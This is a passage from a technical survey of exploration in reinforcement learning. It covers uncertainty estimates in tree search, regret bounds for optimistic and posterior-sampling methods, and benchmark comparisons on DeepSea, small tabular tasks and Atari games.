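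Successor Uncertainties was tested on a problem like the ten-step example, with up and down randomly assigned to the two actions in each state. An agent using the uncertainty equation did no better than random exploration. Successor Uncertainties and Bootstrapped DQN both solved long versions of the task, but Bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation to perform similarly. Successor Uncertainties may still underestimate uncertainty, because it treats its estimates of where actions lead as exact.

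An agent that uses upper confidence bounds does not have this problem, because its bounds contain no random draws. If the action that leads onwards has the higher bound at every step, the agent always takes it.

### What the counts in a search tree measure

DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero plan each move with *Monte Carlo tree search*. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, while MuZero learns a model of how the environment responds to its actions. Both simulate many sequences of moves from the current state and store them as a tree. Each simulation follows the tree until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, adds that state, and uses a neural network to estimate its value. The search then updates the average return of every action along the path.

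To choose an action within a simulation, the search uses a rule called PUCT, which picks the action with the highest

average return + C × P(a) × √(total simulations) / (1 + N(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that a trained policy network gives to the action, C is a constant, and N(a) is the number of simulations in the current search that have chosen the action in this state. The second term resembles a count bonus for exploration, but it counts simulated moves rather than real experience.

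Suppose a search has spent 36 simulations on move A and 13 on move B, with P = 0.5 for both and C = 1. The bonus is 0.5 × 7/37 = 0.09 for A and 0.5 × 7/14 = 0.25 for B. These numbers would be the same whether the agent had played A a million times in the real environment and B never, or the reverse. The bonus distributes simulations sensibly among the moves, but it does not measure what the agent has yet to learn about the environment.

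More simulations do not solve this, because they rely on the same networks. If the value network has never seen a reward and predicts zero everywhere, a search too short to reach the reward finds no sign of it. Randomness in the choice of real moves provides some exploration, which *Deep Exploration by Planning With Uncertainty in Deep Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Oren, 2022) describes as "rudimentary, uninformed random exploration".

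### Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search

Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, keep the count bonus and add a second one for epistemic uncertainty. The average return in the rule becomes

average return + β × σ

where σ is the uncertainty about that average and β sets how much the agent explores.

To calculate σ, each simulation carries a variance back through the tree along with its return. The variance starts as the uncertainty about the new state's value, estimated by a network trained with the uncertainty Bellman equation. The agent uses a higher estimate if RND or a visit count indicates that the state is unfamiliar. At each step back towards the current state, the search multiplies the variance by γ² and adds the uncertainty about that step's reward. AlphaZero also needs this variance, even when the rules and rewards are known, because its value network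 is trained on limited experience.

The search then has to combine the results of many simulations. Suppose that 100 of them pass through the same action and each has a standard deviation of 0.3. If their errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.03. But all the simulations use the same networks, so they may all be wrong in the same way. Oren and colleagues therefore average the standard deviations, which gives 0.3. Assuming independence would make the agent appear more certain as it ran more simulations, even without new experience.

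Along a single path, they add variances, which assumes independent errors. They note that the errors of neural networks may not be independent, and that adding standard deviations instead would be safe.

They also prove an upper confidence bound for an agent that knows how the environment responds and has to learn only the rewards. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the agent adds 1/√δ standard deviations, which is about 4.5 for a probability of 95%. The proof does not extend to learned models of the environment's responses, such as MuZero's.

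In the DeepSea experiments, half the episodes used the exploration bonus and half had β set to zero. The episodes without the bonus gave the networks examples of the policy they were meant to learn, since training only on exploratory behaviour can be unstable.

The table shows results on a 40 × 40 grid. The middle agent in each group estimates uncertainty with the same kind of network and adds it when choosing a real move, but does not use it in the search. The averages include only the runs that found the goal.

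| Model of the environment | Agent | Average steps to the goal | Runs that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given (AlphaZero) | Uncertainty in the search | 10,539 | 94% of 35 |
| Given (AlphaZero) | Uncertainty outside the search | 22,801 | 91% of 35 |
| Given (AlphaZero) | No uncertainty estimate | – | 0% of 20 |
| Learned (MuZero) | Uncertainty in the search | 14,339 | 100% of 23 |
| Learned (MuZero) | Uncertainty outside the search | 29,945 | 57% of 21 |
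| Learned (MuZero) | No uncertainty estimate | – | 0% of 20 |
| Learned to predict the real states | Uncertainty in the search | 15,241 | 95% of 20 |
| Learned to predict the real states | Uncertainty outside the search | 22,497 | 85% of 20 |
| Learned to predict the real states | No uncertainty estimate | – | 0% of 20 |

With the given model, using uncertainty in the search more than halved the average number of steps. For MuZero, the advantage is larger than the averages suggest, because 43% of the runs without uncertainty in the search never found the goal. Oren and colleagues attribute the improvement to better estimates, which the search produces by combining predictions from many possible futures. Their maps of the grid support this explanation, because the search assigned high uncertainty to states leading to unvisited areas more consistently than the network alone did. But the search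 also lets the agent plan several moves towards an unfamiliar state, which could help even if the estimates were no better.

The MuZero agents also had information that would not be available in most tasks. During the search, a copy of the real environment tracked the true states, and a table supplied the exact visit count for each one. The agents that learned to predict the real states used RND instead, and the search still improved their results.

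Oren and colleagues also tested AlphaZero on writing programs in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The agent writes up to ten numbers between 0 and 15, which allows about a trillion programs, and receives a reward only when its program passes every test. One task was to output each input unchanged. The shortest known solution has six numbers, and there are about 17 million sequences of that length.

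Over 15 runs, the agents that used uncertainty in their search solved this task with far fewer samples than ordinary AlphaZero. One of them counted visits to each complete state, including the program written so far. Another counted only the example's input and output before and after running the program, so if two programs had the same effect, it treated them as equally familiar. The second agent found a correct program much earlier, and since both used the same search, the difference came from what each one counted.

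## What the proofs show

A proof can compare two versions of an algorithm that differ only in their uncertainty estimate, which is hard to do in experiments with neural networks. Most results are *upper bounds* on an agent's regret that hold at least with high probability. The bounds depend on the number of states S, actions A, steps per episode H, and total steps T. Researchers usually leave out constants and logarithms and compare how fast the bounds grow.

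A larger upper bound on regret does not prove that an agent performs worse, because the bound may be well above the agent's actual regret. A *lower bound* means that every agent, however well it estimates its uncertainty, has at least that much regret on some task.

### A bonus that uses the variance

The clearest case comes from Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, UCBVI, adds a bonus to Q-values computed from a table, as MBIE-EB does. They analysed two bonuses, which are roughly

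H/√N and σ/√N

where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value, estimated from the transitions so far. The generic bonus uses H instead, which is the largest possible value if each reward lies between 0 and 1. σ describes randomness in the outcome, so it is aleatoric. But σ/√N is the typical error of an average of N outcomes, which more data would reduce, so it measures epistemic uncertainty.

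The regret bound is of order H√(SAT) with the generic bonus and √(HSAT) with the variance-based one, which is smaller by a factor of √H. The smaller bound matches the lower bound for this setting up to logarithmic factors.

The factor comes from a limit on how much an episode's total reward can vary. The total lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H². By the law of total variance, this variance equals the expected sum of σ² over the steps of the episode. For example, suppose a coin toss at the start decides whether a 25-step episode yields 25 tokens or none. The first step then has a large σ, but every later step has a σ of zero because the total is already determined.

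With 25 steps, the values of σ² add up to at most 625, so σ averages at most 5, while the generic bonus uses 25 at every step. After 100 visits to each state, the generic bonuses along the path add up to 25 × 25/10 = 62.5, and the variance-based ones add up to at most 25 × 5/10 = 12.5, which is smaller by a factor of at least 5, or √25.

The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, known rewards, a known episode length and transition probabilities that stay the same throughout the episode. The advantage appears only in long runs, with T at least H³S³A. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, this minimum is two million steps. With constants included, the bound is higher than the largest possible regret until the agent has taken more than 60 billion steps, and the generic bonus has the smaller bound until about 15 trillion steps. The result therefore describes how regret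 grows, and can't be used to predict which bonus will do better in a run of ordinary length.

### Posterior sampling against optimism

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many states. Before each episode, the agent draws a complete set of rewards and transition probabilities from its posterior and follows the best policy for that draw. Osband and Van Roy (2016) argue in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that PSRL is more efficient than optimism based on a separate confidence interval for each state and action.

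Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states at random, and the reward in each state has noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 1,000 tries, the agent has visited each state about ten times, so each estimated reward is typically off by 1/√10 = 0.32. An optimistic agent that raises every estimate by this amount also raises the action's value by 0.32. But the errors in the 100 states mostly cancel, so the estimate of the action's average reward is typically off by only 1/√1,000 = 0.03. The agent overstates its uncertainty about the action's value by a factor of √100 = 10. In a posterior sample, the rewards are too high in some states and too low in others, so these errors also mostly cancel.

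Osband and Van Roy also prove that PSRL's average regret is at most about twice the regret bound that a standard type of proof gives for any optimistic algorithm. Given the data so far, the true task and the sampled task have the same probability distribution, so the best policy for each has the same value on average. Average regret therefore comes only from the gap between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled task and what it earns in the true one. The optimistic algorithm's confidence intervals limit this gap, even though PSRL never computes them.

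They suspected that an optimistic algorithm could match PSRL only by using confidence sets that take too much computation. UCBVI, which Osband helped develop, achieves the best worst-case rate without such sets. Earlier optimistic algorithms allowed for errors in all S transition probabilities of an action. UCBVI allows for error only in the average value of the next state, a single number, and each episode takes about as much computation as solving a known task. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves more generally that every algorithm that is optimistic about the model of the task has an equivalent that is optimistic about values.

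UCBVI still adds a separate bonus for each state and action. If we extended it to unknown rewards, it would overstate the uncertainty in the example with 100 states. It can still reach the optimal rate because the lower bound comes from harder tasks, where the agent has to learn about each state separately.

The proof that posterior sampling reaches that rate came later. Osband and Van Roy proved an average regret of order H√(SAT) and conjectured √(HSAT). *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that unmodified PSRL achieves the optimal rate when rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step. The result holds for any prior, including one that links different states and actions, but it assumes that the agent samples from the exact posterior and plans perfectly.

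One experiment suggests that the differences between the bounds reflect real differences in learning time. Osband and Van Roy used a chain of N states in which only moving right at every step earns a reward. They compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with separate confidence intervals, and with a version of PSRL that adds random noise of about H/√n to each Q-value. The bounds suggest that learning time should grow as N³ for PSRL, N⁴ for the noisy version and N⁵ for UCRL2. The measured growth for chains of up to 100 states was close to these predictions. However, the N³ prediction relied on a bound they had only conjectured, and the chain was much harder than a typical task drawn from PSRL's prior.

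### How small the bonus can be

UCBVI's bonus also contains a logarithm, which makes it large enough to cover the errors in all episodes at once. With a million episodes, the logarithm multiplies σ/√N by at least √(ln 1,000,000) ≈ 3.7, even for an action the agent has tried very often.

Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, make the logarithm shrink as visits accumulate. For K episodes, they replace it with

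ln(B/(Nσ²)), where B = HK/(SA)

and never let it fall below 1. In the task with ten states, two actions and ten steps, a million episodes give B = 500,000. If σ is 2, the logarithm multiplies σ/√N by 3.4 after one visit, by 1.6 after 10,000 visits and by 1 from about 46,000 visits onwards. Their bonus also contains other constants and a second term for rarely visited actions.

The agent may now underestimate the value of the best policy. Zamir and colleagues split the regret into a part due to overestimation, which grows with the bonus, and a part due to underestimation, which grows as the bonus shrinks. Their choice of B balances the two and removes the logarithms from the main term of the regret bound. For long runs, expected regret then matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. A better estimate of uncertainty therefore cannot improve the worst-case growth rate in this setting,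 and the algorithm that achieves this rate needs only visit counts and estimated variances.

### Average-case and worst-case regret

UCBVI's bounds are *worst-case*, meaning they hold for every task that meets the assumptions. PSRL's bounds are on *Bayesian regret*, which is regret averaged over tasks drawn from the agent's prior. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) had already shown how to turn proofs about UCB algorithms into Bayesian bounds for posterior sampling.

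A worst-case bound also holds on average, but an average bound may not hold for every task. Suppose an agent finds the best machine immediately on 99% of tasks and never finds it on the other 1%, where it loses 0.2 tokens per play. After 1,000 plays, its average regret is 2 tokens, but its worst-case regret is 200.

According to *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020), ordinary Thompson sampling in linear bandits can keep losing reward at a constant rate for a time that grows exponentially with the number of features d. This can happen when the prior or the noise doesn't match the algorithm's assumptions, even if the real noise is smaller than assumed. Earlier worst-case proofs cover a version that avoids this problem by multiplying the posterior variance by about d, which deliberately overstates the uncertainty.

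*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) widens the posterior by giving each observation less weight. With ten features and a weight of 1/10, a hundred plays count as only ten. The paper proves a regret bound of order d^(3/2)√T log T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of plays. This matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling, but optimistic linear algorithms achieve about d√T.

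### Stopping too early

Kolter and Ng (2009) show in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* how an agent can do well on average and still stop exploring too early. They prove that a bonus of at most β/n^p, where β is constant and p is greater than ½, can't guarantee near-optimal behaviour on every task. This result covers the β/n bonus mentioned earlier.

The proof uses two machines. One pays a token on 75% of plays, a rate the agent does not know. The other pays a fixed, known amount slightly less than 0.75. With a bonus of 1/n, we can set the fixed amount at 0.70. Suppose the agent has played the random machine 22 times. There is about a 16% chance that it has won at most 14 times. In that case, its average plus the bonus is at most 14/22 + 1/22 = 0.68, so it switches to the fixed machine. It learns nothing there, so it never switches back and loses 0.05 tokens on average on every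 later play. A bonus of 1/√n would be 0.21 after 22 plays, so an agent with 14 wins would keep playing the random machine.

Kolter and Ng also prove a positive result for a bonus that shrinks as 1/n. Their algorithm, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), adds β/(1 + n) to each reward, where n includes the counts implied by the prior. They compare it with the *Bayes-optimal* policy, which maximises expected reward over the next H steps, accounting for everything the agent might learn. With β = 2H², BEB performs within ε of this policy on all but about SAH⁶/ε² steps. The proof assumes known rewards and Dirichlet priors, which generalise beta distributions to more than two outcomes.

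A bonus of order 1/n is enough here because one more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total. The agent's possible gain from learning more therefore also shrinks at that rate, which is faster than its uncertainty shrinks. Even the Bayes-optimal policy can settle on the worse action. With only ten plays left, for example, switching to the better machine would gain half a token, which may be less than the reward lost while finding out which machine is better. Whether this counts as stopping too early depends on whether we care about average performance over the prior or performance on each task.

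The constants in these proofs are again far from the best practical values. On a chain of five states with H = 6, the theorem requires β = 72, but the best value Kolter and Ng found was 2.5. With tuned bonuses, BEB earned more reward than MBIE-EB on this chain.

### Epistemic uncertainty in the objective

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, also start from an agent's posterior, but they change how uncertainty enters the reward. If the agent adds a bonus to its estimated reward, an early mistake in the estimate still affects what it does. EUBRL uses a weighted average instead:

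(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × E

E is the epistemic uncertainty about the reward and the next state, multiplied by a constant η. P is E divided by its largest possible value, so P lies between 0 and 1. At first, the agent seeks out uncertainty and ignores the estimated reward, but it relies more on the estimate as it gathers data. It plans with these rewards and its average transition probabilities, then updates its posterior.

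As an example, let E = η/√N with η = 2, so P = 1/√N, and suppose that the estimated reward is 0.5.

| Visits N | Weight P | Uncertainty E | EUBRL's reward | Estimated reward plus E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

After 16 visits, E is smaller than the estimated reward, so EUBRL's reward falls below the estimate. This makes the formula slightly pessimistic, so η has to be large enough to keep it from happening too early. With η = 20, it would happen only after 1,600 visits. In their sample-complexity proof, Ma and Lee choose η according to the task and the desired accuracy, so EUBRL can avoid Kolter and Ng's negative result, which applies to a fixed constant.

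For discounted tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove that regret is at most of order

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5

once T is at least S³A/(1 − γ). This matches the lower bound apart from logarithms. For small ε, the number of steps on which the policy is more than ε worse than the best one is of order SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³). With a discount factor of 0.99, the last term contributes a factor of a million, compared with a trillion in the earlier bound for MBIE-EB.

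These results don't clearly show that the posterior itself improves exploration. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) had already reached the same regret rate with a version of UCBVI, which uses a variance-based bonus. Ma and Lee's basic proofs also set the uncertainty to 1/√N, so they depend on visit counts. Ma and Lee do show that high uncertainty about the chosen action or the best one lowers part of the regret bound, but this affects only constants and smaller terms.

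The proofs also extend to agents with priors, provided that the epistemic uncertainty shrinks at the rate 1/√n and the prior's influence on the predictions fades enough as data arrive. A Dirichlet prior on transitions with a normal prior on mean rewards meets these conditions if the agent knows the noise level.

A Normal-Gamma prior, which is also used to estimate the noise level, can fail if a machine pays exactly the same amount several times in a row. The estimated noise can then approach zero, which makes the epistemic uncertainty shrink too fast. Ma and Lee still used this prior in their experiments because it adapts to differences in noise, and they suggest keeping its initial parameters small to limit the risk.

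### The cost of a wrong prior

Ma and Lee prove that with η = 1, a confidently wrong prior can make EUBRL choose the worse of two machines forever. Kolter and Ng saw a milder effect in simulations, where a strong but wrong prior reduced BEB's rewards. Such a prior gives the agent a poor model of the task and shrinks the bonus that would lead it to correct the model.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give a general limit on this cost for Thompson sampling in bandits. If H is now the number of plays and B is the largest possible difference between the arms' mean rewards, using the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

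2H² × ε × B

Here ε is the *total-variation distance* between the two priors, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The H² arises because the wrong prior can change any of the H choices, and each changed choice can affect the agent's rewards for the rest of the run.

With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 2 tokens over 10 plays. Over 50 plays it is 50 tokens, the most the agent could earn, so the limit is useful only for short runs. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some priors do cause losses of this order, but many cause much smaller ones. Suppose machine A pays half the time, and B has a 1% chance of always paying and otherwise never pays. An agent that is certain B never pays has a prior with ε = 0.01. Over 20 plays it loses at most 0.01 × 20 × 0.5 = 0.1 tokens on average. The general limit is 4 tokens, since the two mean rewards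 always differ by 0.5.

If the prior gives the true task some probability, however small, a Bayesian agent should usually approach the best policy given enough time. An agent that is certain B never gives a reward can miss the best policy, because it has no reason to try B and find out.

### What the proofs leave out for neural networks

The bounds for tabular methods are uninformative when states rarely repeat. Even ignoring constants, √(HSAT) is smaller than T only once T exceeds HSA. On a 40 × 40 DeepSea grid, with 820 reachable states, that means more than 65,600 steps. A black-and-white screen of 84 × 84 pixels has 2^7,056 possible states, so no agent could take enough steps. Bounds for linear models replace the number of states with the number of features, but they assume the features are fixed and the linear model fits. Ma and Lee leave open the extension of EUBRL to neural networks.

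The proofs for posterior sampling also assume an exact posterior, which a neural network doesn't have. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) proves that even a small constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to the number of plays, because the agent explores too little to correct its beliefs. For some types of error, forced exploration prevents this growth even if the error remains large. An inaccurate posterior with some forced exploration can therefore have lower long-run regret than a more accurate one without it.

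*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (2020) examines how fast the error must shrink, using an example in which the approximate posterior mixes the true posterior with a single fixed value. If the fixed value makes the agent choose an inferior arm and always has a weight of 1%, the agent wastes about 1% of its plays forever. If the error shrinks only as 1/√n, regret can still grow as √T. To achieve the logarithmic regret of exact Thompson sampling, the error must shrink about as fast as 1/n. Researchers can't easily check this for a deep network, because they don't have the exact posterior to compare against.

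Optimistic agents have a similar problem. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) created optimism by adding random noise to the agent's model of the task. They proved a regret bound of order SH√(AT) for tabular problems. With neural networks, errors in the estimated values caused much more trouble than in tabular problems. After they reduced these errors, optimistic agents matched the best methods of the time on continuous control tasks.

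## Comparisons of whole agents on test problems, Atari games and simulated robots

The proofs hardly apply to neural networks, so most evidence on exploration in deep reinforcement learning comes from experiments. Researchers run several complete agents on the same tasks, repeat each run with different random numbers (*seeds*), and compare the rewards. The scores show which agent did better, but it is harder to tell which part of the agent was responsible.

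### Why dithering fails on DeepSea

DeepSea is the usual test of deep exploration. In the version most experiments use, the bottom right corner always holds a treasure. An agent that moves right at all N steps receives 1 for the treasure minus about 0.01 in penalties for moving right, a total of about 0.99. Always moving left earns nothing, and every other route gives a slightly negative total.

An agent that moves at random takes 2^N episodes on average to reach the treasure, because only one of the 2^N possible sequences of moves leads there. For N = 20, this is about a million episodes, so an agent with a budget of 50,000 has about a 5% chance of reaching the treasure.

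Epsilon-greedy does even worse once its greedy choice is always to move left, which avoids the penalty. With ε = 0.1, the agent then moves right with a probability of 0.05 per step. Even a 10 × 10 grid takes 20^10 episodes on average, or about ten trillion, compared with 1,024 for purely random moves.

Experimenters therefore look at how learning time grows with N. Doubling N from 30 to 60 multiplies the learning time of random exploration by about a billion. Learning time for the ensemble with randomised prior functions grew roughly as N³, so the same doubling would multiply it by about eight.

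### Neural networks on DeepSea

In their 2018 experiments with that ensemble, Osband and colleagues gave each agent up to 500,000 episodes and averaged the results over five seeds. They also tested two sources of randomness that need less computation: *NoisyNets*, which add noise of a learned size to the network's weights, and dropout. Neither solved large grids, even after tuning.

Another of their agents was a DQN that received a bonus of β/√N(s) for each state, where N(s) was the true number of visits. They tried a range of values for β, and none came close to the ensemble with prior functions. This is weaker evidence against visit counts than it looks, because the grid is deterministic and exact counts already show which cells the agent has not visited. An optimistic agent that plans with a table can solve the problem in N episodes using only those counts. The DQN more likely failed because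 of how it used them. Its bonus was assigned to states instead of actions, and the Q-network could learn about a bonus only after the agent had collected it. Osband and colleagues themselves suggest that such agents are inefficient at propagating uncertainty back over many steps.

Schmitt and colleagues ran their agent, which draws its weights from an approximate posterior, with 30 seeds for 10,000 episodes on a 30 × 30 grid. It reached the treasure in more than 70% of all episodes. A DQN with epsilon-greedy did not solve the task, and an agent moving purely at random would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the treasure even once.

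The earlier plot of uncertainty against true visit counts is a useful check on an approximation that could easily have gone wrong. It covers 100 episodes of random moves, in which an agent has less than a 10% chance of following the diagonal for ten rows even once, so most of the route to the treasure was still unvisited. But the plot only tests whether the estimate agrees with a visit count, so it can't show that the estimate is better than a count.

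Their agent matched the 20-member ensemble with prior functions on a broader test, the *Behaviour Suite*, or bsuite. Its exploration score is the share of 62 sparse-reward tasks in which the agent consistently obtains the reward. They tuned the agent's exploration settings, then ran it with 30 new seeds so that lucky runs during tuning could not raise the final score. The ordinary DQN was barely better than random. Both exploring agents did slightly worse than the DQN on tasks that vary the size of the rewards.

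Another experiment by Schmitt and colleagues shows that exploration depends heavily on how an agent uses its uncertainty. Their agent normally uses sampled weights both to choose actions and to calculate the values it learns from. When they used the average weights to calculate those values instead, the exploration score fell sharply, although the formula for the posterior was the same.

### Small problems with exact tables

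Ma and Lee compared their EUBRL agent with several others on two small problems. The agents stored a table of states, which avoids the complications of neural networks. Chain has five states, random transitions and a large reward at the far end. Loop is deterministic and has two loops that start and end in the same state, one with twice the reward of the other. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the scores are total rewards averaged over runs, with 500 seeds for EUBRL.

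| Agent | What directs its exploration | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | Posterior variance, used as a weight and a reward | 3,473 | 395 |
| VBRB | Bonus based on posterior variance | 3,465 | – |
| MBIE-EB | Bonus of order 1/√N | 3,462 | – |
| BEB | Bonus of order 1/N | 3,430 | 386 |
| PSRL | One posterior sample at a time | 3,158 | 377 |
| RMAX | Highest possible reward for any action it has tried too few times | 3,090 | 394 |
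| Mean-MDP | Nothing; it plans with its average beliefs | 3,078 | 233 |

Like EUBRL, Mean-MDP keeps a posterior, but it has no bonus. EUBRL scored 70% higher than Mean-MDP on Loop, so deliberate exploration helped a lot. The source of the bonus mattered much less. On Chain, MBIE-EB used only visit counts and scored 11 points below EUBRL, a gap smaller than the standard error of EUBRL's score, which was 16. On Loop, RMAX, which classifies actions as known or unknown, scored one point below EUBRL, but the gap grew when Ma and Lee added more loops.

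Ma and Lee also tested the agents on DeepSea, with 20 seeds. Most of the agents solved the deterministic version, but PSRL did poorly on larger grids. This is surprising, because PSRL had done much better than optimistic agents on Osband and Van Roy's chain, and sampling from an ensemble had beaten a count bonus in the 2018 DeepSea tests. Ma and Lee suspect that PSRL drew new samples too often, which caused needless exploration when it had almost finished learning. Whether Thompson sampling or optimism does better depends on the details of the agents and the task.

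EUBRL's advantage was clearer on a random version of DeepSea, where moves could fail and both bottom corners gave noisy rewards. It needed fewer episodes than the other agents, and it solved the task in every run when given a prior that encouraged more exploration.

Ma and Lee designed another test, LazyChain, in which giving up can look like the best option. The agent starts in the middle of a chain, N steps from either end. Each step gives a reward of −1 except the last, which gives N − 1 at the left end and 2N − 1 at the right end. With N = 20, the total reward is 19 − 19 = 0 for going left and 39 − 19 = 20 for going right. The agent can also stay where it is for a reward of 0, so staying looks best after a short or incomplete search. EUBRL again solved the task more often and in fewer steps than the other agents.

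It did even better when all the states shared one prior about how moves work. With this prior, an agent that has made a few moves in the middle of the chain can infer that moves near the ends probably work the same way. Separate visit counts for each state can't capture this similarity. So some of the improvement came from the posterior, but only because the designers knew the states were alike.

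### How the test problem affects the ranking

Wahab and colleagues compared VBE, their agent that adds a bonus directly to its Q-values, with Bootstrapped DQN, RND and other agents on four small tasks. The tasks were DeepSea; Mountain Car, in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill; Puddle World, in which the agent crosses a field with puddles that carry a penalty; and River Swim, in which a small reward lies downstream and a much larger one upstream. Each agent had 50,000 steps and 30 runs per task, except on DeepSea, where it had 10,000 episodes and five runs. VBE learned fastest and had the best final performance on all four tasks.

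The comparison used the best settings found for each agent on each task. The search for VBE and Bootstrapped DQN covered 12 combinations of four ensemble sizes and three bonus or prior scales. RND has no ensemble, so its search covered only three settings. The best of 12 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of three, which gives the ensembles a small advantage.

In Wahab and colleagues' test on DeepSea without rewards, Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions visited every cell on grids of size 30 and 35 but not on larger ones. The 2018 ensemble had solved grids of size 60, but with up to 50 times as many episodes. VBE covered the whole 50 × 50 grid with only a single pair of networks. RND covered that grid poorly, partly because of the learning algorithm it was used with. Combined with PPO, which learns action probabilities directly, RND visited many more cells, though still not all.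 Wahab and colleagues suggest that PPO's random choice of actions helped.

One of their control agents was a DQN with a single randomised prior function. It has only one trained network, so its spread of predictions is zero. Yet it was competitive with Bootstrapped DQN on three of the four tasks and clearly failed only on DeepSea. On the other three, much of the benefit of Bootstrapped DQN may therefore have come from random starting values that happened to make untried actions attractive, which does not require an estimate of uncertainty.

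River Swim also favoured some agents by accident. The position in the river is a number between 0 and 1, and the larger reward is normally at 1. Networks with ReLU units tend to start with higher outputs for larger inputs, so an untrained network may already prefer swimming upstream. Wahab and colleagues reversed the numbering because the standard version made agents such as Bootstrapped DQN look better than they were. This did not make the task itself harder.

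Zhao (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Model-Free Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built six small tasks, each isolating one difficulty of exploration: noisy rewards, misleading rewards, sparse rewards, noisy moves, moves that work against the agent, and a large number of states and actions. DeepSea combines misleading rewards with moves that work against the agent. Zhao tested 13 exploration methods with 11,648 combinations of settings. Some consistently improved on ordinary Q-learning, but none did well on all six tasks.

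How the agents represented states also had a large effect. Almost all the methods did much worse with a neural network than with *tile coding*, which covers the state space with overlapping grids and uses their cells as fixed features. However, NoisyNets, RND and randomised value functions did particularly badly with tile coding. A comparison that uses only one representation can therefore give a misleading ranking.

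### Atari games

Atari games are harder to analyse, but they let researchers test agents that learn from images. One early comparison, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), tested four ways of exploring on 14 games: epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling, Boltzmann exploration, which makes actions with higher estimated values more likely, and a bonus based on the errors of a predictive model. Agents with the bonus learned fastest on seven of the games. Training lasted only a tenth as long as in the original DQN experiments, so these results mostly concern early learning.

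Researchers then turned to Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player may need hundreds of correct steps to reach the next reward. DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration hardly scores at all. Bellemare and colleagues made clear progress on the game with pseudo-counts in 2016, and it became the standard test for new bonuses. In 2018, Osband and colleagues ran it with three seeds and found that adding prior functions to an ensemble made a large difference to the ensemble's score.

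These results were hard to compare, because new exploration methods often came with longer training, a different network or a better learning algorithm. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) therefore kept everything else the same in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added each exploration method to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and trained every agent for 200 million frames, using five seeds. The methods were pseudo-counts with two density models, RND, NoisyNets, plain epsilon-greedy and a curiosity bonus based on prediction errors.

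On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. Pseudo-counts with the older and simpler density model reached about 5,000, as good as the newer bonuses. Every method scored higher than in the paper that introduced it, mostly because Rainbow is a stronger learner than the versions of DQN used in those papers. A new bonus tested with a new learning algorithm could therefore appear better than an old bonus when only the learning algorithm had improved.

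The advantage over epsilon-greedy disappeared on the other five hard games. On most of them the methods showed no visible difference, and on Gravitar epsilon-greedy did much better than the other methods. Researchers had classified these games as hard because DQN with epsilon-greedy scored poorly on them. Rainbow did better with the same exploration method, so some of the difficulty must have been in learning from rewards once the agent had found them.

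Bonuses could also lower scores on games where exploration is easy. Pseudo-counts scored lower than epsilon-greedy on four of the five games in a standard training set, while RND and the curiosity bonus matched epsilon-greedy. This is probably because agents with bonuses learn to maximise the reward plus the bonus. If the bonus is still large late in training, the best policy for that sum may not be the best policy for the game. NoisyNets train on the game's reward alone. They did only moderately well on Montezuma's Revenge but had the most consistent results overall.

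Three limitations weaken the study's evidence against the bonuses. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge, so a bonus scaled for that game's very rare rewards could easily be too large in other games. They tested RND without several additional techniques that had been important to its original results. Many newer agents also train for about ten times as many frames, which gives a method that explores slowly but thoroughly more time to raise its score.

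The study's main limitation for our question is that it compares novelty bonuses with dithering. It provides good evidence that directed exploration often brings no benefit on Atari at this budget, but it doesn't show whether a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty about Q-values would have done better.

Wahab and colleagues' Atari tests do include agents that estimate this uncertainty. They ran VBE, Bootstrapped DQN, RND and ACB, another bonus computed from an ensemble, on six games. Each agent had three runs of 25 million steps per game. VBE did better than Bootstrapped DQN on all six. It did about as well as RND on Breakout, Pong and Qbert and slightly worse on Pitfall. RND learned much faster on Gravitar but then fell back to VBE's level, and no agent did well on Private Eye.

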